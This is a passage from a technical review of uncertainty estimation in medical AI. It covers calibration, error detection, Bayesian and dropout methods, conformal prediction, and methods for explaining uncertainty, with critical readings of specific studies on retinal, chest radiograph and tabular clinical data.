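Among the patients with a risk of 0.2, one in five died, so the gap is zero. Among those with a risk of 0.8, 60% died, so the gap is 0.2. The calibration error is therefore 0.10. (Many papers bin by the probability of the predicted class and compare it with accuracy. Here that means a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.7, which also gives 0.10.)

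A model that predicted the overall death rate, 0.4, for all ten patients would have a calibration error of 0. Its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly worse than the first network's, because the Brier score also depends on how well a model separates patients who die from those who survive.

Both measures use only the average prediction, so Patients A and B in the earlier example would count the same despite their different spreads. Good calibration is therefore no evidence that the spread is informative.

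Error detection does test the spread. The usual measure is an AUROC, the probability that a random wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score $u$ than a random right one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{error}} = P(u_{\text{wrong}} > u_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(u_{\text{wrong}} = u_{\text{right}})$$

With a cutoff of one half, the network is wrong about three of the ten patients. Suppose the spread is large for two of those three and for one of the seven it gets right, and small for everyone else. Of the 21 possible pairs of a wrong and a right prediction, the spread is larger for the wrong prediction in 12, smaller in one, and tied in 8. Counting each tie as half gives 16/21, or 0.76. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

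This measure treats all errors alike, which doesn't suit every disease. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses a Bayesian network to grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Missing a sight-threatening case can cause irreversible harm, while a false alarm leads only to a follow-up examination. The paper therefore divides the epistemic uncertainty among the possible grades, to show separately how much of it concerns the dangerous grades.

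### Plain confidence as the baseline

An ordinary network already provides an uncertainty score, which is how close its predicted risk is to 0.5. If the network is well calibrated, 5% of its predictions at a risk of 0.95 are wrong, as are 45% of those at 0.55. The outputs of sampled networks also tend to vary more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1, so this Bayesian spread can detect errors without adding any information to the single prediction. The extra computation is justified only if the spread detects errors that the simpler score misses.

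Many early studies did not test whether the uncertainty finds the model's errors. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (Kurz, Hauser and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 22 studies and found that researchers often plotted how accuracy rose as they discarded the most uncertain predictions. Accuracy usually also rises when researchers discard the predictions an ordinary network is least confident in. One of the reviewed studies compared the two approaches on breast cancer slides and found that Monte Carlo dropout did no better than the ordinary network's output.

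How well an uncertainty method appears to perform can depend heavily on the baseline. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty methods on more than 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 datasets. It ranked the predictions from most to least certain, then averaged the error rate over every possible share of predictions kept, so a lower score is better. For macular degeneration, dropout scored 0.128 and plain confidence scored 0.126. A reference ranking by the predicted probability of disease scored much worse, at 0.407, but that ranking does not measure uncertainty.

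The table gives the results for a general-purpose image network.

| Uncertainty score | Macular degeneration | Diabetic retinopathy | Glaucoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.126 | 0.167 | 0.078 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 passes | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.078 |
| Ensemble of five, aleatoric part | 0.142 | 0.165 | 0.078 |
| Ensemble of five, epistemic part | 0.172 | 0.216 | 0.132 |
| Spread over 20 altered copies of the image | 0.052 | 0.184 | 0.042 |

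Dropout was no better than plain confidence, and the epistemic part of the ensemble's uncertainty was clearly worse. One reason may be that Jebeli and colleagues froze the main network and trained only a small linear layer on top. As with the penalised logistic regression discussed earlier, training such a layer from different random starts leads to similar solutions, so the ensemble's predictions varied little. Training whole networks separately might give a more useful spread of predictions.

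Altering the image doesn't require a posterior, and it helped a lot for two diseases but hurt for the third. These scores depend on accuracy as well as ranking, so a method that makes fewer errors will score better even if it ranks them no better. With a network pretrained on retinal photographs, averaging over altered images made the model worse at distinguishing people with macular degeneration from people without it (AUROC fell from 0.883 to 0.810). The error score still improved from 0.162 to 0.072, probably because the model produced fewer false positives for a rare disease.

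Dropout and ensembles did little to improve calibration either. For macular degeneration, the general-purpose network's calibration error was 0.257 on its own, 0.264 with dropout and 0.270 with the ensemble. Jebeli and colleagues gave the rarer class extra weight in training, which tends to inflate the predicted risk of a rare disease. Averaging several versions of a network that share this bias does not remove it.

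Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, also found that the confidence of the averaged prediction was better for finding errors than the epistemic estimate, mutual information. A network with a Bayesian last layer missed 129 cases of retinopathy. The least confident fifth of its predictions included 57 of them, and the fifth with the highest mutual information included 46. A random fifth would include about 26, so mutual information was still better than chance.

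### A small gain on chest radiographs

The best evidence that a dropout spread adds something comes from Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*. They trained an image network on 137,593 chest radiographs to recognise eight findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around either lung. They used another 34,860 for validation and held out 42,928 for testing, with no patient in more than one group.

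They took each radiograph's prediction from a single pass with dropout switched off and measured its uncertainty as the standard deviation over 30 dropout passes. They therefore tested both scores on the same errors, which makes this a cleaner test than comparing models that make different mistakes.

Confidence alone detected errors with an AUROC of 0.74, averaged over the findings. A logistic regression that combined confidence with the dropout spread reached 0.77. The gain before rounding was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.014 to 0.033. For random pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, the combined score would order about two more pairs in every hundred correctly.

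The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of it may be possible without dropout. Plain confidence is the same for outputs of 0.3 and 0.7. If the network often misses mild findings, an output of 0.3 may be wrong much more often than one of 0.7. A detector that used the output itself could learn this from a single pass, but Hauke and colleagues did not test one. They also counted a finding as present when the radiologist had graded it as uncertain, so some of the errors are debatable.

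They also trained ten networks on between 0.1% and 100% of the data. The average spread was lower with more data, although nothing in the dropout algorithm guarantees this. It also rose late in training as the networks began to overfit, even when individual predictions stayed near 0 or 1. This supports the idea that the spread reflects how well a network generalises. It is weaker evidence about individual patients, since the average over thousands of radiographs can rise even if the spread is no higher for the misclassified ones.

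### What the AI agent gained from a flag

Hauke and colleagues then gave the predictions for 500 test cases to an agent based on OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1. For each finding, the agent had to either commit to the network's answer or escalate, for example by asking a radiologist for a second reading or ordering a CT scan. They varied whether the agent received the dropout uncertainty as well as the prediction, and whether it received raw numbers or a binary flag marking a finding as "elevated risk" or "normal". A logistic regression fitted on the validation set produced the flag.

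The agent escalated 63% of the network's errors when it received the uncertainty as raw numbers, and 79% when it received the same information as a flag. A finding counted as unreliable if its dropout spread was above the median. On unreliable findings, confident misdiagnoses, where the agent committed to a wrong answer, fell from 8.5% to 2.7%.

Both agents in that comparison had the uncertainty, so the fall shows the effect of presenting it as a flag. The Bayesian contribution is the difference between flags built with and without the dropout spread. The flag raised the share of errors escalated by 16 percentage points with the spread and by 11 points without it, so the plain prediction was enough to get about two thirds of the improvement.

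Adding dropout probably had a modest benefit, because both flag agents performed about as well as the error detectors behind their flags, and those detectors had AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.77. The remaining 5 points are a less exact measure of the Bayesian contribution, since the agents with raw numbers may have started from different levels.

Much of the fall in misdiagnoses also came from the agent escalating more often. It escalated 66% of unreliable findings with raw numbers and 84% with the flag, so the share it committed to fell from 34% to 16%. If it had chosen the extra escalations at random, misdiagnoses would have fallen from 8.5% to about 4.0% (8.5% × 16/34). Better selection accounts for only the remaining 1.3 points of the fall. In a real hospital, the extra escalations would take time and require more tests. No clinician took part in the experiment.

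### When the patients change

Epistemic uncertainty should be most useful when patients differ from those in the training data. Retinopathy became a popular test case because large public datasets exist for it. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) trained networks on 35,126 photographs from a public competition, then tested them on photographs taken in India with different equipment.

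Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, tested networks under two changes from the training data. When the new patients had more severe disease, referring more of the uncertain cases to a specialist improved the networks' performance on the remaining cases. When the photographs came from another country, most methods did worse on the remaining cases as more were referred. Referring patients at random would have left performance roughly unchanged, so the uncertainty scores were misleading there. In the overall comparison, however, methods that captured both kinds of uncertainty outperformed ordinary networks.

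Newer networks can fail in the same way. Mardhani trained a last layer designed to be less certain about images unlike the training examples. On photographs from the dataset used for training, the network found 98% of the retinopathy cases. On 1,878 photographs from another dataset, it found 27% and missed 616 cases. The most uncertain fifth of its predictions, ranked by entropy, contained 97 of those missed cases, fewer than the 123 or so expected in a random fifth.

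The networks may fail in this way because they approximate the posterior poorly, but a more exact posterior is not always safer. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) describes a network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It classified ordinary photographs over 5 percentage points more accurately than a single trained network, but on heavily pixelated photographs its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the single network.

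They attribute this to weights that the training data leave undetermined. Suppose a hospital never prescribes a certain drug, so the column recording it is zero for every training patient. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets that column's weights to zero, but a Bayesian network keeps sampling them at random from their prior distribution. These random weights have no effect while the column is zero, but they harm predictions when the model moves to a hospital that uses the drug.

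The random weights can shift the average prediction even when their own average is 0. Suppose a hidden unit replaces negative inputs with zero, and its input would otherwise be 0. If the drug adds a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the unit's average output rises to about 0.4, because only the negative amounts are cut off. This can shift the predicted risk of everyone taking the drug in the same direction, even though the model has no evidence about what the drug does. The same problem arises when two measurements always move together in the training data but later stop doing so.

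Many approximations that need less computation avoid the problem because they stay close to a single trained network. Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training data do not vary, and it improved accuracy on data that differed from the training data. But a clinician could use those weights to recognize that a patient is unusual. Shrinking them protects the average prediction partly by assuming that the unfamiliar feature does not matter. If it does matter, the credible interval could be too narrow.

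### Whether the two uncertainties come apart

Splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts is useful only if the estimates measure different things, but in practice they often rise and fall together. *Position* (2025) cites an ensemble, trained on a large set of photographs, whose two estimates were almost perfectly correlated. It also cites evidence that the two kinds of estimate work about equally well for detecting unfamiliar images and for predicting disagreement between human annotators.

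Some correlation between uncertainty from noise and uncertainty from limited training data is reasonable. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which studies pulse signals measured with light, points out that noisier examples are often also rarer in the training data. But it says that the correlation should be low, and advises caution when using the separate estimates for diagnosis.

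Part of the problem is arithmetic, because a small number of sampled networks cannot produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026, *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*). Suppose four of five networks predict that a patient has no risk of death, and the fifth predicts a risk of 0.1. The average risk is 0.02 and the total uncertainty is 0.141 bits. The formula assigns 0.094 bits to the aleatoric part and only 0.048 to the epistemic part, even though only one network's prediction is uncertain.

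No five networks with the same average risk could have a larger epistemic part. With 50 networks, 49 could give a risk of 0 and one a risk of 1. The average would still be 0.02, but all 0.141 bits would be epistemic. For patients with a low predicted risk, the split can therefore depend on how many networks the researchers sampled.

Confident predictions are affected most, and larger networks tend to be more confident. When Christensen and colleagues trained networks with 4 to 41 million weights on small photographs, the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest. The aleatoric estimate often detected classes of image missing from the training data better than the epistemic estimate, which is meant to detect them. Sampling more networks raised the epistemic share but did not clearly make the two estimates more distinct.

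Separate training appears to work better. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses different weights for the two estimates, training one to predict the model's errors and the other to predict ambiguity in the labels. This substantially reduced the correlation between the estimates on five benchmarks without reducing predictive performance. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that its epistemic estimate tracks errors while its aleatoric estimate tracks ambiguous inputs.

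These results show that the distinction can be practical, but it comes from extra training targets more than from the posterior. A model can learn ambiguity most easily when several people have labelled the same case, such as a panel of radiologists reading one scan. A record of whether a patient died in hospital has only one label, so a model can't learn directly from it how uncertain that patient's outcome was.

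### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids the posterior altogether. It uses past patients to turn any model's output into a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The common "split" version works as follows:

1. Train the network, keeping aside $n$ calibration patients whose outcomes are known.
2. Give each calibration patient a score, equal to one minus the probability that the network assigned to the actual outcome. A high score means a bad prediction.
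3. Sort the scores and find the $k$th smallest, $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of misses.
4. For a new patient, include every outcome whose score would be no higher than $\hat q$.

With 99 calibration patients and $\alpha = 0.1$, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest score. If it is 0.7, the set includes every outcome with a predicted probability of at least 0.3. A patient with a predicted risk of death of 0.9 gets the set "death", while a patient with a risk of 0.5 gets "death or survival" because the prediction is too uncertain to exclude either outcome.

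The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new patient could equally well have been any of the calibration patients. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th. The guarantee does not depend on the network's prior, weights or calibration. A bad network still gets 90% coverage, but its sets will often include both outcomes.

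Mollaali, Howard and colleagues (2025), in *Conformalized-KANs*, apply this to ensembles of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks that predict continuous quantities. If the ensemble's average prediction is $\mu(x)$ and its standard deviation is $\sigma(x)$, the score is $|y - \mu(x)|/\sigma(x)$, and the interval for a new case is

$$\mu(x) \pm \hat q\,\sigma(x).$$

The usual 95% interval sets $\hat q$ to 1.96 and assumes that the spread is right. Here the multiplier comes from the calibration data, and the ensemble only determines which cases get wider intervals. A Bayesian posterior could supply $\sigma(x)$ in the same way. Mollaali and colleagues tested the method on scientific computing problems, not on patients.

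The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over patients, so coverage can be much lower for some groups. Suppose coverage is 94% for the 90% of patients in a common group and 54% for the 10% with a rare condition. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the prediction sets miss the true outcome for almost half of the rare group. The same can happen when the outcome being predicted is a rare disease, because sets that usually leave out the disease are still correct for most people, who don't have it.

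The guarantee is even less informative about an individual patient. A program could ignore the patient's record, list both outcomes for a random 90% of patients and list nothing for the rest. It would have exactly 90% coverage and be useless for every patient. Good scores make the sets more informative, but the guarantee holds even when the sets are uninformative.

Hospitals can calibrate separately for groups they know about, such as men and women. This gives each group its own average guarantee, provided it has enough patients. If a group has fewer than nine calibration patients, the formula for 90% coverage requires a score beyond the largest one available, so every set for that group must include every outcome.

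Jebeli and colleagues applied conformal prediction to their retinal networks with a target coverage of 90%, and actual coverage ranged from about 86% to 95% across the diseases and methods. They drew the calibration photographs at random from the same pool as the test photographs, which makes exchangeability plausible. They did not measure coverage within subgroups or how often the prediction sets contained both outcomes. A hospital with different cameras or patients would need its own calibration photographs with confirmed diagnoses before it could rely on the guarantee.

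## Whether uncertainty can explain a prediction

If an uncertainty score is higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, a clinician can use it to decide which patients to check. Some researchers say that it can also help explain a prediction. In *Explainability and uncertainty*, Salvi, Seoni and colleagues (2025) make a modest version of this argument, which is that heat maps and similar explanations look objective and precise, so people may rely on them too heavily unless they also see how uncertain the explanation is. On this view, a hospital needs both explanations and uncertainty estimates, since neither can replace the other.

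Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* that the usual explanations are unreliable when epistemic uncertainty is high, because few training examples shaped the part of the model they describe. They say the software should then withhold those explanations and report the uncertainty, which they call "an explanation in itself". The user would see the message "This prediction has been made because the model lacks training".

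### One score with two causes

Patient B's sampled networks gave risks of 0.1 and 0.9 in equal numbers, with 0.531 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose they disagree because the patient's potassium level is higher than any in the training data, and that level raises the predicted risk in only half of the networks.

Under Zhu and colleagues' proposal, the clinician would learn that the model lacks relevant data, which is a good reason to hesitate. But Fan objects that a single confidence score can seem opaque, since a surgeon may want to know whether the uncertainty comes from too few similar patients, a fault in the image or the model itself.

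The objection holds for Patient B. If his potassium were normal and the networks instead disagreed in exactly the same way about a rare drug he takes, the score would still be 0.531 bits. A clinician might repeat the blood test if the disagreement were about potassium, or ask a pharmacist if it were about the drug, but the score can't help them choose because it is the same in both cases. The score therefore doesn't explain the prediction, and only helps a clinician judge how far to believe an explanation from another source.

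Zhu and colleagues supply other explanations when epistemic uncertainty is low. If aleatoric uncertainty is high, their software shows a counterfactual, which is a similar case with a different outcome. If aleatoric uncertainty is also low, it shows feature importances from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features. They tested these choices on ten small tabular datasets and on handwritten digits.

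In a heart disease dataset, patients with higher aleatoric uncertainty had closer counterfactuals, with a rank correlation of −0.79. This largely follows from the definitions, because that measure of uncertainty is high when a patient's nearest neighbours have mixed outcomes, and the counterfactual is the nearest training patient with a different outcome. When aleatoric uncertainty was measured with the entropy decomposition, which does not use neighbours, the correlation was only −0.13.

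The evidence for withholding explanations also depends on how uncertainty is measured. SHAP explanations tended to be less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was high, and Zhu and colleagues checked whether this correlation grew stronger after they removed the 30% of cases with the most epistemic uncertainty. It rose in eight of the ten datasets and stayed the same in two with the neighbour-based measure, but rose in only four and fell in five with the entropy decomposition. They also show two rejected explanations that make little sense, one for a glass sample and one for a handwritten digit, but they did not test the proposal with users.

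### How much an explanation varies across the posterior

A more informative approach is to explain every sampled network and see where the explanations differ. In an additive model, the credible bands on the curves already show this. For networks without readable curves, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, start from layer-wise relevance propagation, which shares out a network's output among its inputs by working backwards through the layers. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, its input $i$ receives

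$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{k} x_{k} w_{kj}}\, R_j,$$

where $x_i$ is the value of input $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting it to unit $j$. If a unit with a relevance of 2 receives 3 from age and 1 from blood pressure, for example, age gets 1.5 and blood pressure gets 0.5.

The Bayesian version repeats this for many networks:

1. Draw a set of weights from the approximate posterior. Bykov and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout.
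2. Run the image through that network and propagate the output back to the pixels, which gives one heat map.
3. Repeat until there are enough heat maps. For ordinary photographs they used 100.
4. For each pixel, sort its relevances and report a chosen percentile, such as the 5th.

A map of 5th percentiles is a cautious explanation, because a pixel with a positive 5th percentile supported the predicted class in about 95% of the heat maps. When a network classified a photograph as a castle, the ordinary heat map also highlighted a lamppost that the cautious map left out.

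The same procedure works on a patient's record. Suppose the networks for Patient B, with the high potassium, explain their log-odds as follows.

| | Half the networks | The other half | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium | −2.2 | +2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Age | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Kidney function | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total log-odds | −2.2 | +2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |

The average explanation gives potassium no importance, although the networks differ only on potassium. The posterior percentiles, which run from −2.2 to +2.2, show this difference. Neither a single network nor a single uncertainty score can show it.

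Bykov and colleagues tested the heat maps by replacing the most relevant pixels with random values and measuring how quickly the score for the true class fell. On 1,000 handwritten digits and 300 photographs, the 5th-percentile heat map identified the most important pixels better than the ordinary one, but on the digits it was worse at finding moderately important pixels. Their medical example, a single slide of lung tissue, illustrates the method without testing it. Because the draws come from dropout, the spread of the heat maps depends partly on the dropout rate.

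Salvi and colleagues tried a similar idea on 394 test images of brain scans, using a network that classified each image as one of three kinds of tumour or no tumour. They made 20 heat maps per image with dropout and compared them with the ordinary heat map. The average rank correlation was 0.76 for correct predictions and 0.54 for wrong ones, with spreads of 0.08 and 0.12. If those spreads are standard deviations across images and the correlations are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen wrong prediction would have a less stable heat map than a randomly chosen correct one about 94% of the time.

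That would be excellent error detection, but Salvi and colleagues did not compare it with plain confidence across the test set. They do show that confidence was sometimes high for wrong predictions. They also cite their earlier work on heart recordings, where they disturbed the signal without changing the network. With simulated patient movement, a stability score averaged 0.85 for correct predictions and 0.46 for wrong ones, so some of the benefit is available without a posterior.

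### Stable and still wrong

A stable explanation may not be faithful. Suppose a network's score depends on one blood measurement $x$:

$$f(x) = w\,\big[1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)\big]$$

The score rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to $w$ at $x = 1$ and then stays level. For a network like this, the simplest form of relevance propagation multiplies the input by the slope of the output. The slope is zero for a patient with $x = 2$, so the measurement gets a relevance of zero.

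This is true whatever the value of $w$. Every network in the posterior gives the same explanation, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are both zero. Yet the measurement produces the whole score, which would fall from $w$ to 0 if $x$ were 0. Sampling more networks would not reveal the mistake, because it comes from the explanation method and all the networks share it. (More elaborate propagation rules can behave differently.)

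Salvi and colleagues warn that a model may consistently find the right part of an image but misinterpret it, so even a faithful and stable explanation can accompany a wrong prediction.

### Explaining the uncertainty itself

For Patient B, a clinician would probably most like to know that potassium is what divides the networks. Methods that divide a prediction's uncertainty among its input features are called uncertainty attribution. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, evaluate a version from earlier work by Bley and colleagues, which uses the variation between explanations. If the contributions $R_i$ add up to the output $f$, then

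$$\mathrm{Var}[f] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[R_i] + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}[R_i, R_j].$$

The method gives each feature its own variance, $\mathrm{Var}[R_i]$. For Patient B, it assigns all of the variance, $2.2^2 = 4.84$, to potassium.

Leaving out the covariances can make measurements look like sources of uncertainty that the prediction does not have. Suppose two blood measurements always rise and fall together. Half of the networks give them contributions of +1 and −1, and the other half give them −1 and +1. Every network then makes the same prediction, so the prediction's variance is zero, but each measurement's contribution has a variance of 1.

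Counterfactual methods ask instead what would have to change for the model to become certain. The best known is CLUE, which Antorán and colleagues introduced in *Getting a CLUE* (2020) for Bayesian networks and similar models. It uses a generative model $G$, trained to produce realistic records from a short code $z$. In simplified form, the software searches for

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \Big\{ H\big[y \mid G(z), D\big] + \lambda\, d\big(G(z),\, x^*\big) \Big\}.$$

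The first term is the uncertainty of the prediction for the generated record. The second is the distance between the generated record and the patient's real record $x^*$, and $\lambda$ sets how much distance matters. The differences between the two records are the explanation.

Patient B's prediction has 1 bit of total uncertainty. Suppose that lowering the potassium by three standard deviations makes all the networks predict 0.1, which leaves 0.469 bits. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ per standard deviation, the changed record's total is 0.469 + 0.3 = 0.769, compared with 1 for the original, so CLUE would select the changed record and point to potassium. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the total is 1.069, so the original would be better than this change. The explanation depends on a setting that has no medical meaning, as well as on the quality of the generative model. A clinician who knows that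 the networks would agree at a normal potassium level also still doesn't know which half of them is right at the patient's actual level.

### What egRUE measures

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) estimate uncertainty without a generative model. Their method, egRUE, uses a network in which an encoder compresses the patient's record into a few numbers, a predictor turns those numbers into a prediction, and a decoder approximately rebuilds the original record from the same numbers. The idea is that an unusual record will be hard both to rebuild and to predict from.

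The simpler version adds up the differences between each original value $x_j$ and its rebuilt value $\hat x_j$. The full version gives more weight to features that matter to the prediction. It measures their importance with expected gradients:

$$\phi_j = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\left[(x_j - x'_j)\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial x_j}\right]$$

This compares the patient with others, $x'$, from the training data, and multiplies each difference by the slope of the prediction. The uncertainty due to feature $j$, and the total, are

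$$u_j = \frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_k |\phi_k|}\,\big|x_j - \hat x_j\big|, \qquad u = \sum_j u_j.$$

Wang and colleagues give the example of a 71-year-old man who smokes and drinks. The model wrongly predicted lung cancer, with an uncertainty of 0.916. Smoking contributed 0.48 of this and sex contributed 0.24. An oncologist who saw the result said that a yes-or-no entry for smoking was not enough: "We must know how much he smokes."

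This is more useful than a single score because it helps a doctor decide what to ask the patient. However, the formula has no term for the missing number of cigarettes. The 0.48 means that the model relied on the smoking entry and rebuilt it badly, and the oncologist supplied the medical reason. Wang and colleagues describe the man's body mass index, which contributed 0.00, as good, but it was 17.7, below the usual underweight cutoff of 18.5. A zero means that the model rebuilt the value well or hardly used it, so it doesn't show that the value is healthy.

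The Expected Gradients Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate uses fixed weights in all three parts of its network, so despite its name it has no posterior over weights. It appears alongside a Bayesian network only as a competing method. Its success or failure is therefore not evidence of what a posterior adds.

Reconstruction error also differs from uncertainty about an outcome. Patient A, whose networks all predicted 0.5, might have a typical record. The decoder would rebuild it almost perfectly and egRUE would be close to zero, although both outcomes are equally likely. Wang and colleagues prove that the prediction error lies between two fixed multiples of the reconstruction error, but the proof assumes invertible linear layers. The result also can't apply to outcomes that depend on chance, because it would require a perfect prediction for any perfectly rebuilt record, even if two patients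 with that same record had different outcomes.

### egRUE on four datasets

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of images and on two tables of health records from Singapore, one for lung cancer (17,464 people, 1.9% with the disease) and one for colorectal cancer (20,689 people, 2.6% with it). They report that egRUE detected errors 4% to 53% better than deep ensembles. On the two tables, though, the entropy of a prediction was a stronger baseline than deep ensembles. For a yes-or-no outcome, entropy ranks patients in the same order as plain confidence.

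| | Lung: egRUE | Lung: entropy | Colorectal: egRUE | Colorectal: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection (AUROC) | 0.835 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Correlation with the size of the error | 0.688 | 0.676 | 0.602 | 0.703 |
| Error rate averaged over shares of predictions kept | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| Error rate among the most certain predictions | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.000 |

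Higher is better in the first two rows and lower in the last two. On the lung data, egRUE was slightly better in every row, but its error-detection score had a standard deviation of 0.101 over ten runs, five times its lead. On the colorectal data, it was no better at detecting errors and made more mistakes among its most certain predictions.

The image results are stronger. On retinal scans, egRUE detected errors with an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.757 for deep ensembles and 0.701 for a Bayesian network. On blood cell images, its AUROC was 0.930. Wang and colleagues had added images from other sources to both test sets, and these made up half of the blood test set. Reconstruction error is very good at recognizing unfamiliar images, and egRUE separated the two sources of blood images with an AUROC of 0.997. If most of the errors were on the added images, recognizing their source would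 explain much of egRUE's success at detecting errors. Recognizing unfamiliar images could still be useful to a hospital that buys a new microscope.

To test the explanations, Wang and colleagues removed the features that egRUE considered most uncertain and retrained the model. On the colorectal data, the model's performance held up better than when they used the simpler version to choose the features. They take this as a sign that egRUE had correctly identified the uncertain features, but removing features that the model never needed would have had the same effect.

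### Five experts and nine questions

Wang and colleagues also asked five medical experts to judge nine images of blood cells. The model was right with low uncertainty on three images, wrong with high uncertainty on three, and wrong with low uncertainty on the other three. For each image, the experts saw the prediction and its uncertainty score and said how far they agreed. They then saw the egRUE explanation and said whether it had increased, reduced or not changed their confidence in the prediction.

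Before seeing any explanation, the experts agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 answers (40%), so they still accepted mistakes even with an uncertainty score. The 30 answers came from only five people, and even if the answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 22% to 58%.

Wang and colleagues define "calibrated trust" as confidence that rises when the model is right and falls when it is wrong. They report that the explanations moved confidence in those directions in the first two groups of cases, but they give no significance test. In both groups, the uncertainty score was already low when the model was right and high when it was wrong. The experts may have become more confident in the right predictions simply because the explanation agreed with the score.

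Cases where the model was wrong but seemed certain are a harder test, because the explanation has to correct a misleading score. The results in these cases were mixed, and in 4 of the 15 answers the experts became more confident in a wrong prediction. They said that the explanation matched their own doubts about the image, which seems a reasonable response to a system that appears to report its uncertainty honestly.

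The study did not measure whether the experts classified more cells correctly after seeing the explanations. It also had no comparison group that saw an ordinary heat map or looked at the image again. The results make a larger trial worthwhile but cannot show that egRUE improves decisions.

### Metrics that disagree

Without a large trial, researchers evaluate uncertainty attributions with computed metrics. Schiller and colleagues assembled eight such metrics and applied them to attributions for wine ratings and handwritten digits. They used no medical data, but the problems they found are not specific to wine ratings.

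The table gives some results for wine, with dropout as the source of uncertainty. Integrated gradients adds up the slope of the prediction along a path from a baseline to the patient's values (here, the wine's). LIME fits a simple model to small variations of the input. LIME and this version of SHAP both use random sampling, which adds variation unrelated to the network.

| | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
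|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking when repeated (higher is better) | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Same direction when repeated (higher is better) | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Change after small changes to the input (lower is better) | 24.1 | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Rise in rank of a deliberately distorted feature (higher is better) | 0.715 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |

Repeating the SHAP calculation put the features in an essentially random order, yet in the second row SHAP looks almost as repeatable as the other methods. It also has the best score for stability under small changes. This is probably because SHAP spread the uncertainty almost evenly over all 11 features. Its attributions had an entropy of 2.378, close to the maximum of $\ln 11 = 2.398$. Attributions this even hardly change from one wine to the next, but they are useless for deciding what to measure.

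Faithfulness is also hard to test. The usual method replaces the features with the highest attributions and checks whether the uncertainty falls. But the replacement can create an input unlike anything in the training data, which adds uncertainty. On the digit images, the methods' scores on this test were almost uncorrelated across images, with a rank correlation of 0.036.

Schiller and colleagues also designed two kinds of metric to check whether the attributions assign an increase in uncertainty to the right features. One measures whether distorting a feature raises its rank, as in the last row of the table. The other compares the attributions with a mathematical approximation. The two kinds gave almost unrelated scores, which Schiller and colleagues interpret as a sign that the metrics measure different aspects of the same property. They recommend using several metrics, and leave open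 whether any of them predicts what people find useful.

### What explanations do for clinicians

Researchers have tested explanations of predictions with clinicians much more than explanations of uncertainty, and the results are mixed. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave clinicians written cases to diagnose. An AI model's predictions raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over working unaided, and predictions with explanations raised it by 4.4 points. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations, which might have exposed the bias, did not significantly improve accuracy, and most of the loss remained.

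Other studies have also found small benefits. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map, but the gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. Explanations helped more in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), where they raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7%, although 20 of them did worse.

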